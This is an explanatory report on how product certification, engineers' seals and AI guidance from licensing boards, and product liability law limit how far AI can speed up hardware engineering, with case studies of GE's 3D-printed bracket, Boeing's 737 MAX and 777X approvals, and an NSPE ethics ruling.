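# Product certification as a brake on AI automation of hardware engineering

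## What product certification is and which products need it

Product certification is the process of showing that a physical product meets the safety rules that apply to it. The maker often has to get an outside body to agree that it does. Aircraft, cars, ships, medical devices and nuclear reactors all go through some version of this process. In many cases the law forbids the maker to sell or use the product until someone has accepted the evidence. The approval step is the point at which this acceptance is required.

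Any forecast of how fast AI will take over hardware design has to allow for product approval, which adds work, people and waiting time that a faster design tool does not remove by itself. The effect varies enormously by product. A jig for a company's own factory needs no approval, while a new type of airliner can take five to nine years to certify.

### One bracket, from requirement to approval

In November 2018 the engine maker GE Aviation, now GE Aerospace, announced that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved a new bracket for the Boeing 747-8's GEnx-2B engine. The bracket is part of the system that opens the fan cowl doors on the ground so mechanics can reach the fan compartment. GE had milled the old bracket from a solid block of metal, wasting about half the metal. The new one is 3D-printed from metal powder melted by lasers. According to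 GE Aerospace's *Readying the first additive manufactured part for the GEnx engines* (2018), it weighs 10% less and cuts waste by as much as 90%.

An engineer designing a part like this starts with its requirements, which include the loads it has to carry, the space it has to fit, the heat and vibration around it, and a target weight. The engineer models a shape, calculates the stresses and fatigue life, and picks a material. Manufacturing affects these choices early. GE's team chose a cobalt-chrome alloy over a traditional nickel one because it made the build faster, and shaped the brackets to interlock so that one print run would produce all four that an aircraft needs. Someone then has to choose the printer settings, make samples, load them until they fail, inspect finished parts for pores and cracks, and document all of it.

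A company can do most of this work, including designing, printing and breaking as many brackets as it likes, without anyone's permission. But it cannot ship engines with the new bracket until the FAA has accepted the change to the engine's design. That requires compliance evidence, meaning the analyses, tests and documents that show a design meets each applicable rule. GE went from design to production in under ten months, which the manager in charge described as a first for the team. GE did not report how much of that time went to engineering and how much to approval. The case is still a useful comparison for the airliner timelines later in this report, because it shows a small change to an approved engine clearing approval within a year.

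Engineers distinguish two sorts of checking in a project like this. Verification means checking the design against its written requirements: does the bracket carry the specified load? Validation means checking that the requirements suit the real use: is the specified load the one the bracket will meet when a mechanic opens the door in a strong wind? A bracket can pass verification and still fail in service because someone wrote down the wrong load. (In medical devices, validation usually means showing that the finished device meets its users' needs, which is close but not identical.)

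A competent maker would do both even if no regulator required it. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, from the maker's own declaration to outside testing. Type approval is a narrower procedure in which an authority accepts a design, and that acceptance covers every unit built to it. In aviation, this is usually called type certification.

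### AI that designs a product and AI inside it

If an AI tool had designed the GE bracket, the part bolted to the engine would still be a piece of cobalt-chrome with no software in it. An inspector could measure it, load it and check it for cracks as with any other bracket, and the regulator's main question would still be whether it is strong enough.

Now suppose an airliner carried a neural network that found the runway in camera images. Somebody would have to show how the network behaves on images nobody had tested. That is much harder to prove, and most writing on "AI certification" is about this problem. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places its duties for high-risk products on AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and an engineer's drawing tool is normally neither.

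The subject here is AI that designs products, not AI that operates inside them. Forecasters can go wrong by treating evidence about one as evidence about the other. An authority might take years to accept a neural network in the cockpit while approving any number of parts that an AI tool helped design. Flight software written by an AI system counts as AI-designed, like a bracket designed with an AI tool, because the code no longer changes once it is written, and engineers can review and test it.

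### Four kinds of approval step

Much engineering work needs no outside approval. This includes the jigs, fixtures, test rigs and production machines that companies design for their own use, and prototypes that never leave the laboratory. Workplace safety law still applies to them. A prototype may need approval once it leaves the laboratory. For example, a prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it may fly.

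A second group of products can be sold on the maker's own declaration that they meet the rules. Most goods with the CE mark, which the EU requires on certain categories of product, are sold this way. The maker of a power drill tests it, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the drill on the market. Authorities can later ask for the file or order the drill withdrawn. US law treats the crash safety of cars similarly. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the regulator checks samples and orders recalls after the cars are on sale. Emissions are an exception, since a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a model. Products in this group don't have to wait for an outside body to approve their safety, so the time this step takes depends on the maker's own testing.

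Other products need an outside assessor that is not part of the state. In the EU, a maker of higher-risk medical devices has to satisfy a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before they go on the market. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises a European Commission survey released in August 2025. In the survey, 60% of notified bodies reported that certifying a quality system and a product together takes 13 to 18 months, and another 29% reported 19 to 24 months.

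On average the file spent 58% of that time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. A manufacturer who answered every question overnight would still have to wait for the notified body's 42%. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete, cited in 39% of refusals.

These durations start when a contract is signed, so they exclude any wait before that, which may matter. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that by the end of February 2026 manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications under the EU's medical device regulation, and notified bodies had signed 20,698 agreements to assess them. The bodies had issued 18,010 certificates, up from 12,177 a year earlier. The gap between applications and certificates is an imperfect measure of the backlog, because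 one application can lead to several certificates and some applicants withdraw. A newer EU regulation also sets maximum times for each stage. *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a page by the consultancy I3CGlobal, lists 30 days for reviewing the application and signing the contract, 120 for the quality-system audit, 90 for the technical documentation and 20 for the decision, or 260 days in total if the stages run one after another.

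Ships also depend on outside assessors. A classification society such as DNV or Lloyd's Register reviews the drawings, and its surveyors visit the yard during construction. The country whose flag the ship will fly usually authorises the society to issue safety certificates on its behalf. Because review and construction overlap, a single figure for "time to approval" means little for ships.

The remaining products need approval from the state itself. Aircraft are the best documented case. The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and an amended certificate, which covers a new version of an approved type, takes three to five. Nuclear reactors take a comparable time. The American company NuScale applied for certification of its small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued it in January 2023. The certification covered only the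 design, so anyone wanting to build the reactor still needed a licence for the site.

Cars in the EU also belong in this group, because a manufacturer needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a model. In the United States, the manufacturer could sell the same car after certifying for itself that the car meets the crash standards. The kind of approval a product needs therefore depends as much on local law as on how dangerous the product is.

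| Product | Who decides | What the maker submits | Time before sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory jig, bench prototype | The company itself | Nothing | No outside wait |
| Power drill, EU | The maker | Nothing in advance; keeps a technical file | No outside wait |
| Car, US (crash safety) | The maker | Its own certification of the car | No outside wait |
| Higher-risk medical device, EU | Notified body | Technical documentation, quality system for audit | IPN: 13 to 18 months at most bodies |
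| Ship | Classification society, often acting for the flag state | Drawings and calculations, access to the yard | Overlaps with construction |
| Car, EU | National type-approval authority | Documents and vehicles for testing | Varies with the test programme |
| Airliner, US | FAA | Certification plans, analyses, test results, aircraft for inspection | FAA: 5 to 9 years for a new type, 3 to 5 for an amended certificate |
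| Reactor design, US | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety analysis of the design | About six years for NuScale |

Engineers at one company often work in several of these rows. The team that designs an aircraft bracket also designs the fixture that holds it during machining and the rig that tests it, but only the bracket needs FAA approval. An estimate of how much engineering work is slowed by certification should therefore count the hours engineers spend on products that need it. An estimate based on a list of regulated industries will overstate the share, because it includes work on the fixture and the rig.

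### How aircraft type certification works

Aviation has the most elaborate approval step and the best public description of it. Two parts of the US federal regulations govern it for airliners. Part 21 sets the procedure, and Part 25 contains the technical standards that a transport-category airplane has to meet (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026). FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, two of which concern the factory. An older outline, FAA's *Original Design Approval*, has five, running from conceptual design to the period after certification, but the order of the work is much the same.

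The maker begins by briefing the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applying for a type certificate. The FAA assigns a project manager, works out how many staff it needs and makes a first assessment of the risks. The application date generally determines which version of the rules the aircraft must meet. According to CustomsMobile's copy of Part 21, an application for a transport aircraft stays valid for five years and any other for three, unless the FAA agrees at the start that the product needs longer. A maker that overruns may have to meet newer rules.

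Next the FAA establishes the certification basis, the set of rules for this particular aircraft. Most of these rules come directly from the published standards. Where the standards do not fit, the FAA can write special conditions for a novel feature, grant an exemption, or accept that a different solution is equally safe. For example, in a notice for one version of a Bombardier business jet, the FAA added conditions on access to the airplane's internal electronic systems. Those conditions apply only to that applicant and that feature. An unusual design therefore brings extra negotiation before testing begins, which would matter if AI tools tended to produce unusual designs.

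The maker then drafts certification plans that set out how it will show compliance with each regulation. The means of compliance varies by rule and might be a calculation, a simulation, an inspection or a flight test. The FAA reviews the plans, decides whether each method is technically sound and agrees on the criteria for passing. This stage determines much of the later workload. If the plan for a bracket calls for a physical load test, even an excellent AI-generated stress analysis does not replace the test unless the maker first persuades the FAA to accept analysis as the means of compliance.

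The next phase, which the FAA describes as the most rigorous, is testing and analysis. The maker supplies engineering data and safety assessments and runs ground and flight tests. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches its drawings, because otherwise the tests wouldn't show anything about the design. The FAA issues a Type Inspection Authorization before official flight tests begin. If a test reveals a problem, the maker has to fix it, and may then have to revisit analyses that looked complete.

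Producing evidence that a product meets a requirement is separate from deciding that the evidence is good enough. That decision is called a compliance finding. The FAA makes findings on individual details and on the airplane as a whole. Its certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists for nearly all US civil aviation products. It leaves many findings to people the manufacturer employs or pays, a practice called delegation.

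At the end, the maker certifies that the design meets the agreed basis, a final board meets, and the FAA issues the type certificate. The certificate covers the aircraft "and all component parts", so a bracket has no certificate of its own. The FAA gives permission to manufacture in series separately, by examining the factory and its quality system and issuing a production certificate.

Few projects go through the whole sequence with an entirely new design. FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* explains that a major change to an approved aircraft, engine or propeller goes through its own process, which ends in an amended or supplemental certificate. The GE bracket was a modest design change. Boeing made much larger changes for the 737 MAX 8 and 9, which were approved as amendments to the certificate of the previous 737 generation. That took from application in January 2012 to approval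 in March 2017, slightly longer than the FAA's usual range for an amendment.

### The 737 MAX 7 and the 777X

The 737 MAX 7, the smallest member of the same family, took far longer. It first flew in March 2018, and Boeing aimed to have it approved before the end of 2022, but the FAA did not issue the amended certificate until 3 August 2026, more than eight years after the first flight (Gulf Times, *Boeing's smallest 737 Max jet finally secures FAA approval*, 2026). In its statement on the approval, the FAA (2026) referred to "almost a decade of extensive review". About 30 MAX 7s had already been assembled by then, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, so neither design nor manufacture was holding up the first deliveries at the end.

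Boeing was also responsible for some of the delay. In September 2022, three months before Boeing's target date, the FAA had accepted just under 10% of the aircraft's system safety assessments, which analyse what happens when each system fails. Another 70% were at "various stages of review and revision", according to the FAA letter quoted in Reuters' *FAA says Boeing has not completed work needed for 737 MAX 7*. AIN's *Boeing Preaches Safety Ethic as Work on Max 7, Max 10 Persists* (2022) adds that Boeing had not yet submitted six of the assessments. In October, Reuters reported, the FAA wrote again to say that it could not complete some reviews because Boeing's submissions lacked information about the human behaviour they assumed in catastrophic hazards.

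Then, in 2023, it emerged that the engine anti-ice system could cause overheating if it ran continuously. The FAA was concerned that the heat might weaken the structure around the engine inlet, and Boeing had to redesign the system. Gulf Times calls the fault the largest technical obstacle of the programme.

The authorities did cause other delays. After two crashes of the larger MAX 8 killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the requirements and the FAA overhauled how it certifies Boeing aircraft. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) attributes the MAX 7's late approval both to this closer scrutiny and to Boeing's technical problems. American Machinist's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7* identifies the most recent cause as the FAA's months of on-site supervision at Boeing's factories, which followed a structural failure on a MAX 9 in flight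 in January 2024. Responsibility for that delay is hard to assign, because the FAA chose to supervise but did so in response to a failure on a Boeing aircraft. Neither Boeing nor the authorities were responsible for the delay caused by the pandemic.

None of these accounts gives the number of months each cause added. A document in "review and revision" goes back and forth, so even the FAA's own count does not show who was waiting for whom. Still, the late safety assessments of 2022 and the anti-ice redesign from 2023 were mainly Boeing's to fix. A forecaster who counted the full eight years as a fixed regulatory delay would overstate how long the approval step alone takes and treat a very troubled programme as normal.

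The final paperwork is easier to see with the MAX 10, the longest version. Boeing finished its flight-test campaign in late July 2026, after 976 flights and more than 2,060 hours. *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon,' Boeing CEO Says* (Vasile, 2026) reports that in mid-September the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, thought Boeing had three items left to deliver and told investors that "all the real work is done now". The FAA still had to review more documents than for the MAX 7. It certified the plane in October, as Boeing (2026) announced with its quarterly results. The certificate thus came two to three months after the last test flight, although Boeing and the FAA had started working on the documents long before that flight.

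Boeing's large 777X has had a different mix of problems. Boeing launched it in 2013, planned to have it in service in 2020 and now expects the first delivery in 2027, a delay of about seven years. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes the programme as more than five years behind schedule. Engine compressor problems pushed the first flight into 2020. A cracked thrust link, part of the structure that connects engine and wing, grounded the test fleet for five months in 2024. An engine durability problem followed in 2025. By July 2026 the test aircraft had flown more than 4,800 hours, according to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026).

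Ortberg has told investors that the recent slippage comes from the certification process and not from any new technical fault. Airways' *Boeing 777X certification delay pushes toward 2027* gives some support for this. It reports that the head of the FAA has suggested the 777X will wait behind the two MAX versions and so move into 2027. But Vasile reports that Ortberg also said in September 2026 that Boeing could not start the tests for long flights over water until it had fixed an engine seal problem, and that GE would probably need more testing than planned. Boeing still expected deliveries in 2027, according to Vasile. The wait at the FAA and the seal problem are delaying the aircraft at the same time, so removing only one might save little time.

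### Three things "AI takes over" can mean

Forecasts of AI in hardware engineering are often unclear about what they predict. They may refer to the share of engineering tasks that AI does, the number of hours human engineers spend on each approved design, or the calendar time until approval, measured from either the start of the project or the application.

The share of tasks that AI takes over can be very different from the savings in engineer hours and project time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bracket project takes 1,000 engineer hours over ten months, six of which go on printing, testing and the authority's review. AI tools then take over 80% of the tasks on the project plan. Those tasks used to take engineers 600 hours, and checking the AI's results now takes them 150, so total engineer hours fall to 550, a cut of 45%. The tools also halve the four months of design work, so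 the project takes eight months instead of ten, a cut of 20%.

In real projects, hours per approved design may not fall along with design effort. The business-jet maker Gulfstream planned a family of five models with similar flight decks, flight controls and maintenance procedures, partly so that work on one would serve the others. Yet its president, Mark Burns, said in AIN's *Gulfstream's Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026) that certifying each of the first three was like "starting over". The FAA concentrated on the high-risk issues only with the fourth, the G800. Burns was arguing for a lighter process and had reason to stress the burden. If his description is fair, reusing a design saved Gulfstream less certification work than one would expect, and the same could happen with variants of an approved product that AI generates with little effort.

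Calendar time also needs a stated start and finish. GE's ten months ran from design to production, the FAA's five years for the MAX 8 and 9 ran from application to certificate, and the usual figure of eight years for the MAX 7 starts at its first flight. Forecasting engineering employment mainly requires the hours, while forecasting when airlines will fly AI-designed aircraft requires the calendar time. A survey in which engineers report that AI now does most of their tasks would be of very little use for predicting that date.

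## Who must sign a design and how much checking the signature requires

A named person usually has to sign a design before an authority or a client accepts it. In the United States, the plans for a bridge or a water plant carry the personal seal of a licensed professional engineer. For an aircraft part, the signer is usually an engineer at the manufacturer who is authorized to approve technical data. AI can produce drawings and calculations much faster than anyone can read them, so the time a signer must spend on each design may limit how much AI can speed up engineering work.

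### Seals and authorised signatures

US states license engineers individually. A candidate typically needs an accredited degree, about four years of supervised experience and passing scores on two exams. A licensed engineer may seal a document only if they had responsible charge of the work, which means direct control over it.

Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for North Carolina's licensing board, explains what the state's rules require for this control. Engineers must examine the work while it is in progress and at the end, and have the authority to change or reject it. They must know the project's limitations and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. They must also keep the calculations and drawings, because they have the burden of proving responsible charge.

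The FAA appoints designated engineering representatives to approve aircraft design data instead of requiring a state seal. They are experienced engineers, each authorised in a stated field such as structures or engines. Some work for one manufacturer and others are consultants. Large manufacturers such as Boeing instead hold a company-wide authorisation, under which selected employees make the findings. Before approving a bracket's stress report, a representative must review the data and conclude that they show compliance with the relevant regulations. The representative then signs a form that lists the report and those regulations. A different specialist may have to sign for the same bracket's fire resistance.

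In the EU, a company that designs airliners needs approval as a design organisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company's compliance verification engineers check and sign the documents that show compliance. EASA requires this check to be independent, so a verification engineer may discuss a stress report with the people who wrote it but may not have helped write it. The head of the design organisation then declares to EASA that the design complies.

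Neither authority sets a minimum number of hours for these checks. A verification engineer might read a routine report in an afternoon, but might build a separate computer model to check a part whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

In principle, the EASA arrangement suits AI-generated work better than the engineer's seal does, because a compliance verification engineer is supposed to check a report that they did not help prepare. A licensed engineer generally may not seal plans that were finished without their involvement, however good the plans are.

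### NSPE's ruling on an engineer who used AI

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes rulings on sample cases. In September 2025 the society's newsletter, *PE Matters* (2025), announced five new rulings, including case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The rulings are advisory, since only state boards can take away a licence, but case 24-2 applies the idea of responsible charge to AI in unusual detail.

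The case concerns "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer. A client wanted a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had been observing for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had recently retired. Engineer A therefore used AI tools for both jobs, including newly released drafting software that Engineer A had never used before.

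For the report, Engineer A fed the client's information into the software and got a first draft after a few rounds of prompts. Engineer A then reviewed the draft thoroughly, checked key facts against journal articles, and ran phrases through a search engine to check for plagiarism. After making small changes to the wording, Engineer A sealed the report and sent it to the client, marked as a draft. The client asked for minor edits and said the report read as if two people had written it.

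Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review, adjusting some elements to suit the site. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the plans lacked key safety features that local regulations required. The client sent the plans back for revision. Engineer A had not mentioned using AI for either document.

The ethics board ruled that using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had checked the text properly, but had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and left out required technical citations. The board also found that using AI drafting tools for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing the plans without having maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output.

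In the ruling's discussion, the ethics board described AI's contribution as large enough to warrant disclosure, but it concluded that there is no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it. The board recommended that engineers consider disclosing AI use when it plays a significant role.

The ethics board drew on case 90-6, a precedent about 35 years old. In that case it decided that engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design software, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or other engineers had done so under their direction and control. Even then the board expected AI to come next and worried that engineers would use software as a "crutch". A later case, 98-3, involved a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. The board found it unethical for an engineer with no experience of facilities design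 to offer facilities design services relying on the disc. Engineer A, by contrast, had the necessary competence but did not use it to check the plans.

NSPE defines responsible charge as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer, or someone under the engineer's supervision and control, must make the engineering decisions. Reviewing documents after they are prepared does not count if the reviewer was not involved in the design.

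This definition is hard to apply consistently to both halves of the case. AI drafted the report too, and Engineer A did most of the checking afterward. Yet the ethics board accepted that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control, and compared the review to how an engineer would check an intern's draft. Engineer A had supplied the inputs for both documents, so the main difference was how carefully Engineer A checked the results.

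The ruling therefore allows AI to draft a design if an engineer checks it thoroughly. A stricter board could still use the definition to reject the work if the engineer got involved only at the end. It is safer to treat the tool like an intern, as the ethics board recommends. The engineer sets the constraints in advance, challenges the proposed solution and accepts it only after understanding it, which takes time during the design work as well as after it.

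### How strict the state boards are

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has taken a light approach, concluding that its existing rules were adequate. Its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Under the opinion, engineers should review AI output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, and should not use AI to work in fields where they lack competence.

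North Carolina went much further in July 2025. Its licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to oversee all the data that go into it and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should use only data verified as accurate and complete, and keep records of inputs, processing methods and validation.

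The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state licensing boards, took a position between these two. Its delegates adopted a statement on AI at their August 2025 meeting, according to NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025). In it, NCEES asks engineers to check AI output independently before relying on it and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions behind it. An independent check can be much quicker than reproducing the whole analysis. For example, an engineer could use a simple hand formula to check a beam sized by AI.

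The NCEES statement doesn't bind the states. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees with a cover letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which said that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule. The letter also reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

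Florida's board (FBPE) has a related problem with work that firms send to other states or overseas. A Florida engineer must review, oversee and seal such work, and FBPE warns against stamping drawings without meaningful oversight. In *Artificial intelligence and the engineer*, Raybon, the board's executive director, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. If a board decided that engineers could not do this for some kinds of output, extra review hours would not help.

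Differences between states will probably persist for a while. In the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, told investigators to expect inconsistent guidance. Cornett's test for a complaint is whether AI was the right tool, whether it was used in the right way under proper oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output.

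NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the August 2026 meeting, none with AI as its stated topic, though one committee suggested that NCEES could offer a "living AI databank" of what each state allows. An engineering firm that works in several states may find it simplest to follow the strictest rule everywhere, in which case North Carolina's guidelines would also affect work in other states.

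### How much hardware engineering the seal reaches

Most engineers who design manufactured products in the United States never have to seal a design. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets manufacturers' employees design products without an engineering licence. FBPE describes Florida's requirement as covering engineering services "offered to the public". That wording does not cover employees who design pumps for a pump manufacturer, because the company sells the public pumps rather than engineering services. North Carolina also exempts manufacturers' internal engineering, so its demanding AI guidelines do not apply to an unlicensed employee designing an engine bracket there.

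Despite the exemption, an outside consultancy that designs the pump for the manufacturer will often need a licensed engineer, and so will the firm that designs the factory building. Some technical codes also require an engineer's certification even when state law exempts the work. For instance, the American code for nuclear plant components requires a qualified engineer to certify certain design documents.

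A common rough estimate is that one in five US engineers has a licence. The share is much higher in civil engineering than in aerospace or electronics, where employers seldom need a seal. The estimate depends on who counts as an engineer. Adding up the states' licence totals does not give a reliable number of licensed people, because many hold licences in more than one state and would be counted each time. The director of Ohio's board reported in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) that about half of its roughly 30,000 registered engineers and surveyors lived outside the state, and guessed that well over half of the residents also held licences elsewhere.

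The one-in-five figure also doesn't measure the share of design hours that need a seal. Licensed engineers do some work that needs no seal, and unlicensed engineers prepare much of what their licensed colleagues seal. For aircraft, cars and medical devices, the authorities' own procedures, and the manufacturers' authorised signatories where they exist, will probably matter much more than state AI guidance.

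In Canada, provinces regulate engineers, and their exemptions for manufacturers are generally narrower. Ontario's exemption, for example, covers employees' work on machinery that their employer uses in production, but not the design of products the employer sells. In Newfoundland and Labrador, anyone who practises engineering has to register with the provincial regulator, PEGNL. More of the people who design products in Canada are therefore subject to a professional body's AI rules.

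Those rules are fairly demanding. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), approved in May, tells engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails. They must verify its outputs independently, "using traditional methods or professional judgment", and keep records that an investigator could audit. They must also disclose any AI use that materially influences a document, which NSPE did not require. The guideline says engineers can't inspect the internal logic of most tools built on large language models, and asks for closer human review to compensate.

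Some of this work is done only once. If a firm spends 100 hours testing a tool and then uses it on 50 designs, the testing adds two hours to each. Verifying the outputs has to be repeated for every design, but the guideline does not require the engineer to be able to reproduce them without AI. Newfoundland's approach could therefore take fewer hours per design than North Carolina's, even though it requires more disclosure.

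### How review time limits output per engineer

Suppose a design takes an engineer 200 hours without AI, and an AI tool can do everything except the checking that the signer must do personally. If the checking takes 40 hours, the engineer can complete five designs in the time that one used to take. If the engineer has to reproduce the result independently, bringing the total to 120 hours, output rises only about 1.7-fold. These hours are invented, but for any design, the increase in output equals the old hours divided by the hours that people still have to spend.

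| Hours the engineer spends per design | Designs in 2,000 working hours | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no AI) | 10 | 1 |
| 120 | about 17 | 1.7 times |
| 80 | 25 | 2.5 times |
| 40 | 50 | 5 times |
| 20 | 100 | 10 times |

The results are upper limits because they assume that AI does everything else without help. If the engineer also spends 20 hours preparing data and correcting the tool's mistakes, the fivefold gain falls to 3.3-fold and the 1.7-fold gain to 1.4-fold. A better AI model could remove those 20 hours, but it could raise output beyond the limit in the table only if it also made the signer's checking faster, for example by producing work that is easier to follow.

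Under North Carolina's guidelines, the figure of 120 hours may be far too pessimistic, because an engineer must be *capable* of reproducing the output, which doesn't necessarily mean reproducing it every time. The text supports this reading. According to a later passage, engineers should be able to understand and replicate results and "if necessary" reproduce them, and "if necessary" would be an odd phrase if they had to reproduce every one. Even Evans's blunter version requires only that the work be reproducible.

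An engineer might then reproduce a sample of designs in full and review the rest. If a review takes 40 hours and a reproduction takes 120, reproducing one design in ten brings the average to 48 hours per design, so output rises 4.2-fold. Output rises 3.3-fold if the engineer reproduces one in four and 2.5-fold if it is one in two. By the same arithmetic, output would rise 4.2-fold at a firm that needs a seal on only one project in ten but has to reproduce every sealed design.

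Engineers may reproduce more of the work than the text strictly demands. They have to prove responsible charge if the licensing board asks, and a completed independent calculation is much better proof than a claim that they could have done one. They may also worry about being sued after a failure. But the licensing board will rarely ask. Evans reports 164 cases in the 2025 financial year, of which about 48 (29%) concerned professional engineers. The state had roughly 34,000 professional engineers, or about 700 for every case. Many engineers may decide that a thorough review with good notes is enough.

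Engineers also need time to maintain their skills. An engineer who only reviews AI output for five years may no longer be able to do the analysis unaided, so a firm might have its engineers work through some designs without AI for practice. If this practice took a tenth of their working time, a fivefold gain would fall to 4.5-fold.

For routine work, then, North Carolina's requirement probably preserves most of the fivefold gain, and 1.7-fold is a sensible low case for a forecast. Unusual designs are harder to judge because the guidelines do not specify whether "the output" means the shape or the finding that it is strong enough. Suppose an AI tool searches thousands of shapes and proposes an unusual bracket. An engineer could confirm its strength in a few days with conventional stress-analysis software, but might never arrive at the same shape without AI. If "the output" means the shape,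 the engineer could not seal the design, however many hours the checking took.

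## Who pays when a signed-off design fails

The engineer who signs a design often does not pay if the product injures someone. The injured person can usually claim more easily from the manufacturer, and might also claim from the company that sold the AI tool. How the law divides the loss among the engineer, the manufacturer and the AI company affects how much checking each will insist on before relying on AI.

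### Negligence and strict liability

Courts judge an engineer accused of negligence by the standard of care, the skill and diligence they expect of a competent professional in the same position. An engineer does not promise a perfect design, so missing a flaw that a careful colleague could also have missed is not negligence, however bad the injury. Both sides normally call other engineers to testify about what competent people in the field do.

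Under strict product liability, the manufacturer pays if the product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if everyone who worked on it was careful. For design flaws in the United States, this is closer to a test of conduct than it sounds. Many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, so courts still have to assess engineering judgment. But the injured person doesn't have to find out who made the mistake.

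### A claim over one failed bracket

Suppose an engine maker uses an AI tool to design a bracket like GE's for the system that opens the fan cowl doors. The tool uses a fatigue strength measured on polished metal, but the printed bracket has a rough surface and will crack much sooner. An engineer employed by the engine maker reads the stress report, misses the error and signs it. Two years later the bracket breaks and a door falls on an airline's mechanic. In the United States, the mechanic would normally receive workers' compensation from the airline and could not sue it. The remaining possible defendants are the engineer, the engine maker and the AI vendor.

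The negligence claim against the engineer depends on how carefully the engineer checked the fatigue value. If competent engineers would have compared it with data for printed metal and this one did not, the engineer fell below the standard of care, and it is no defence that an AI tool chose the number. If the error came from a reference that the whole profession trusted, the claim would probably fail. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence and has far more money, so the mechanic's lawyer has little reason to pursue an employed engineer personally. An outside consultant is more exposed to a personal claim and relies on professional liability insurance. Strict liability generally does not apply to either of them, because they provide a service and do not sell the product.

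The strict liability claim against the engine maker is much stronger. The mechanic can point to a reasonable alternative design, because a slightly thicker bracket would have held and added little cost. It hardly matters whether a person or an AI tool designed the original bracket.

The AI vendor is the hardest of the three to sue. In a negligence claim, the mechanic would have to show that the vendor built or tested the tool carelessly, and the vendor would reply that the engineer was supposed to check the result. Strict liability applies only if the tool is a product, and US courts have not settled whether software is one. In the 1980s, federal appeals courts treated Jeppesen's printed charts for landing aircraft as products and applied strict liability to errors in them. In 1991, one of the same courts refused to extend this to a guide to edible mushrooms, because it regarded the guide's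 contents as ideas and the charts as technical tools. An AI program that generates part geometry looks more like the charts, while an AI-written report for one client looks more like a professional service.

The engine maker may also struggle to recover its payment from the vendor. Licences for engineering software commonly make the customer responsible for verifying results and cap the vendor's liability at roughly the fees paid. If the engine maker pays the mechanic $2 million and the cap is a $50,000 annual fee, it gets back at most 2.5%. The mechanic never agreed to the licence, so the cap does not limit the mechanic's own claim against the vendor. Companies outside engineering pass on risk similarly. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

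### What certification does and does not protect against

A certificate lets the manufacturer sell the product, but it usually doesn't prevent an injured person from suing. In most US states, compliance with safety regulations is evidence that a design was reasonable, but a jury can still find the design defective. Breaking a safety regulation that covers the risk can be enough to establish a defect.

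Medical devices are the main exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the strictest form of federal device approval blocks most state-law claims that the approved design was unsafe. The Court had ruled in 1996 that the quicker route, which most moderate-risk devices use, gives no such general protection. For aircraft, a federal appeals court held in 2016, in a case about a small airplane's carburettor, that a type certificate does not by itself prevent a lawsuit over the design.

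Injured people can seldom make the regulator pay. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable for how it had checked and certified a Boeing 707 that later caught fire in flight. A manufacturer whose AI-designed part passes FAA review therefore still bears most of the risk of an undetected defect. This gives it a financial reason to check beyond what the FAA requires, and it would still have that reason if the FAA shortened its review.

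### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the directive applies, after a correction to the original date, to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December that year. The old rules continue to cover products sold before then.

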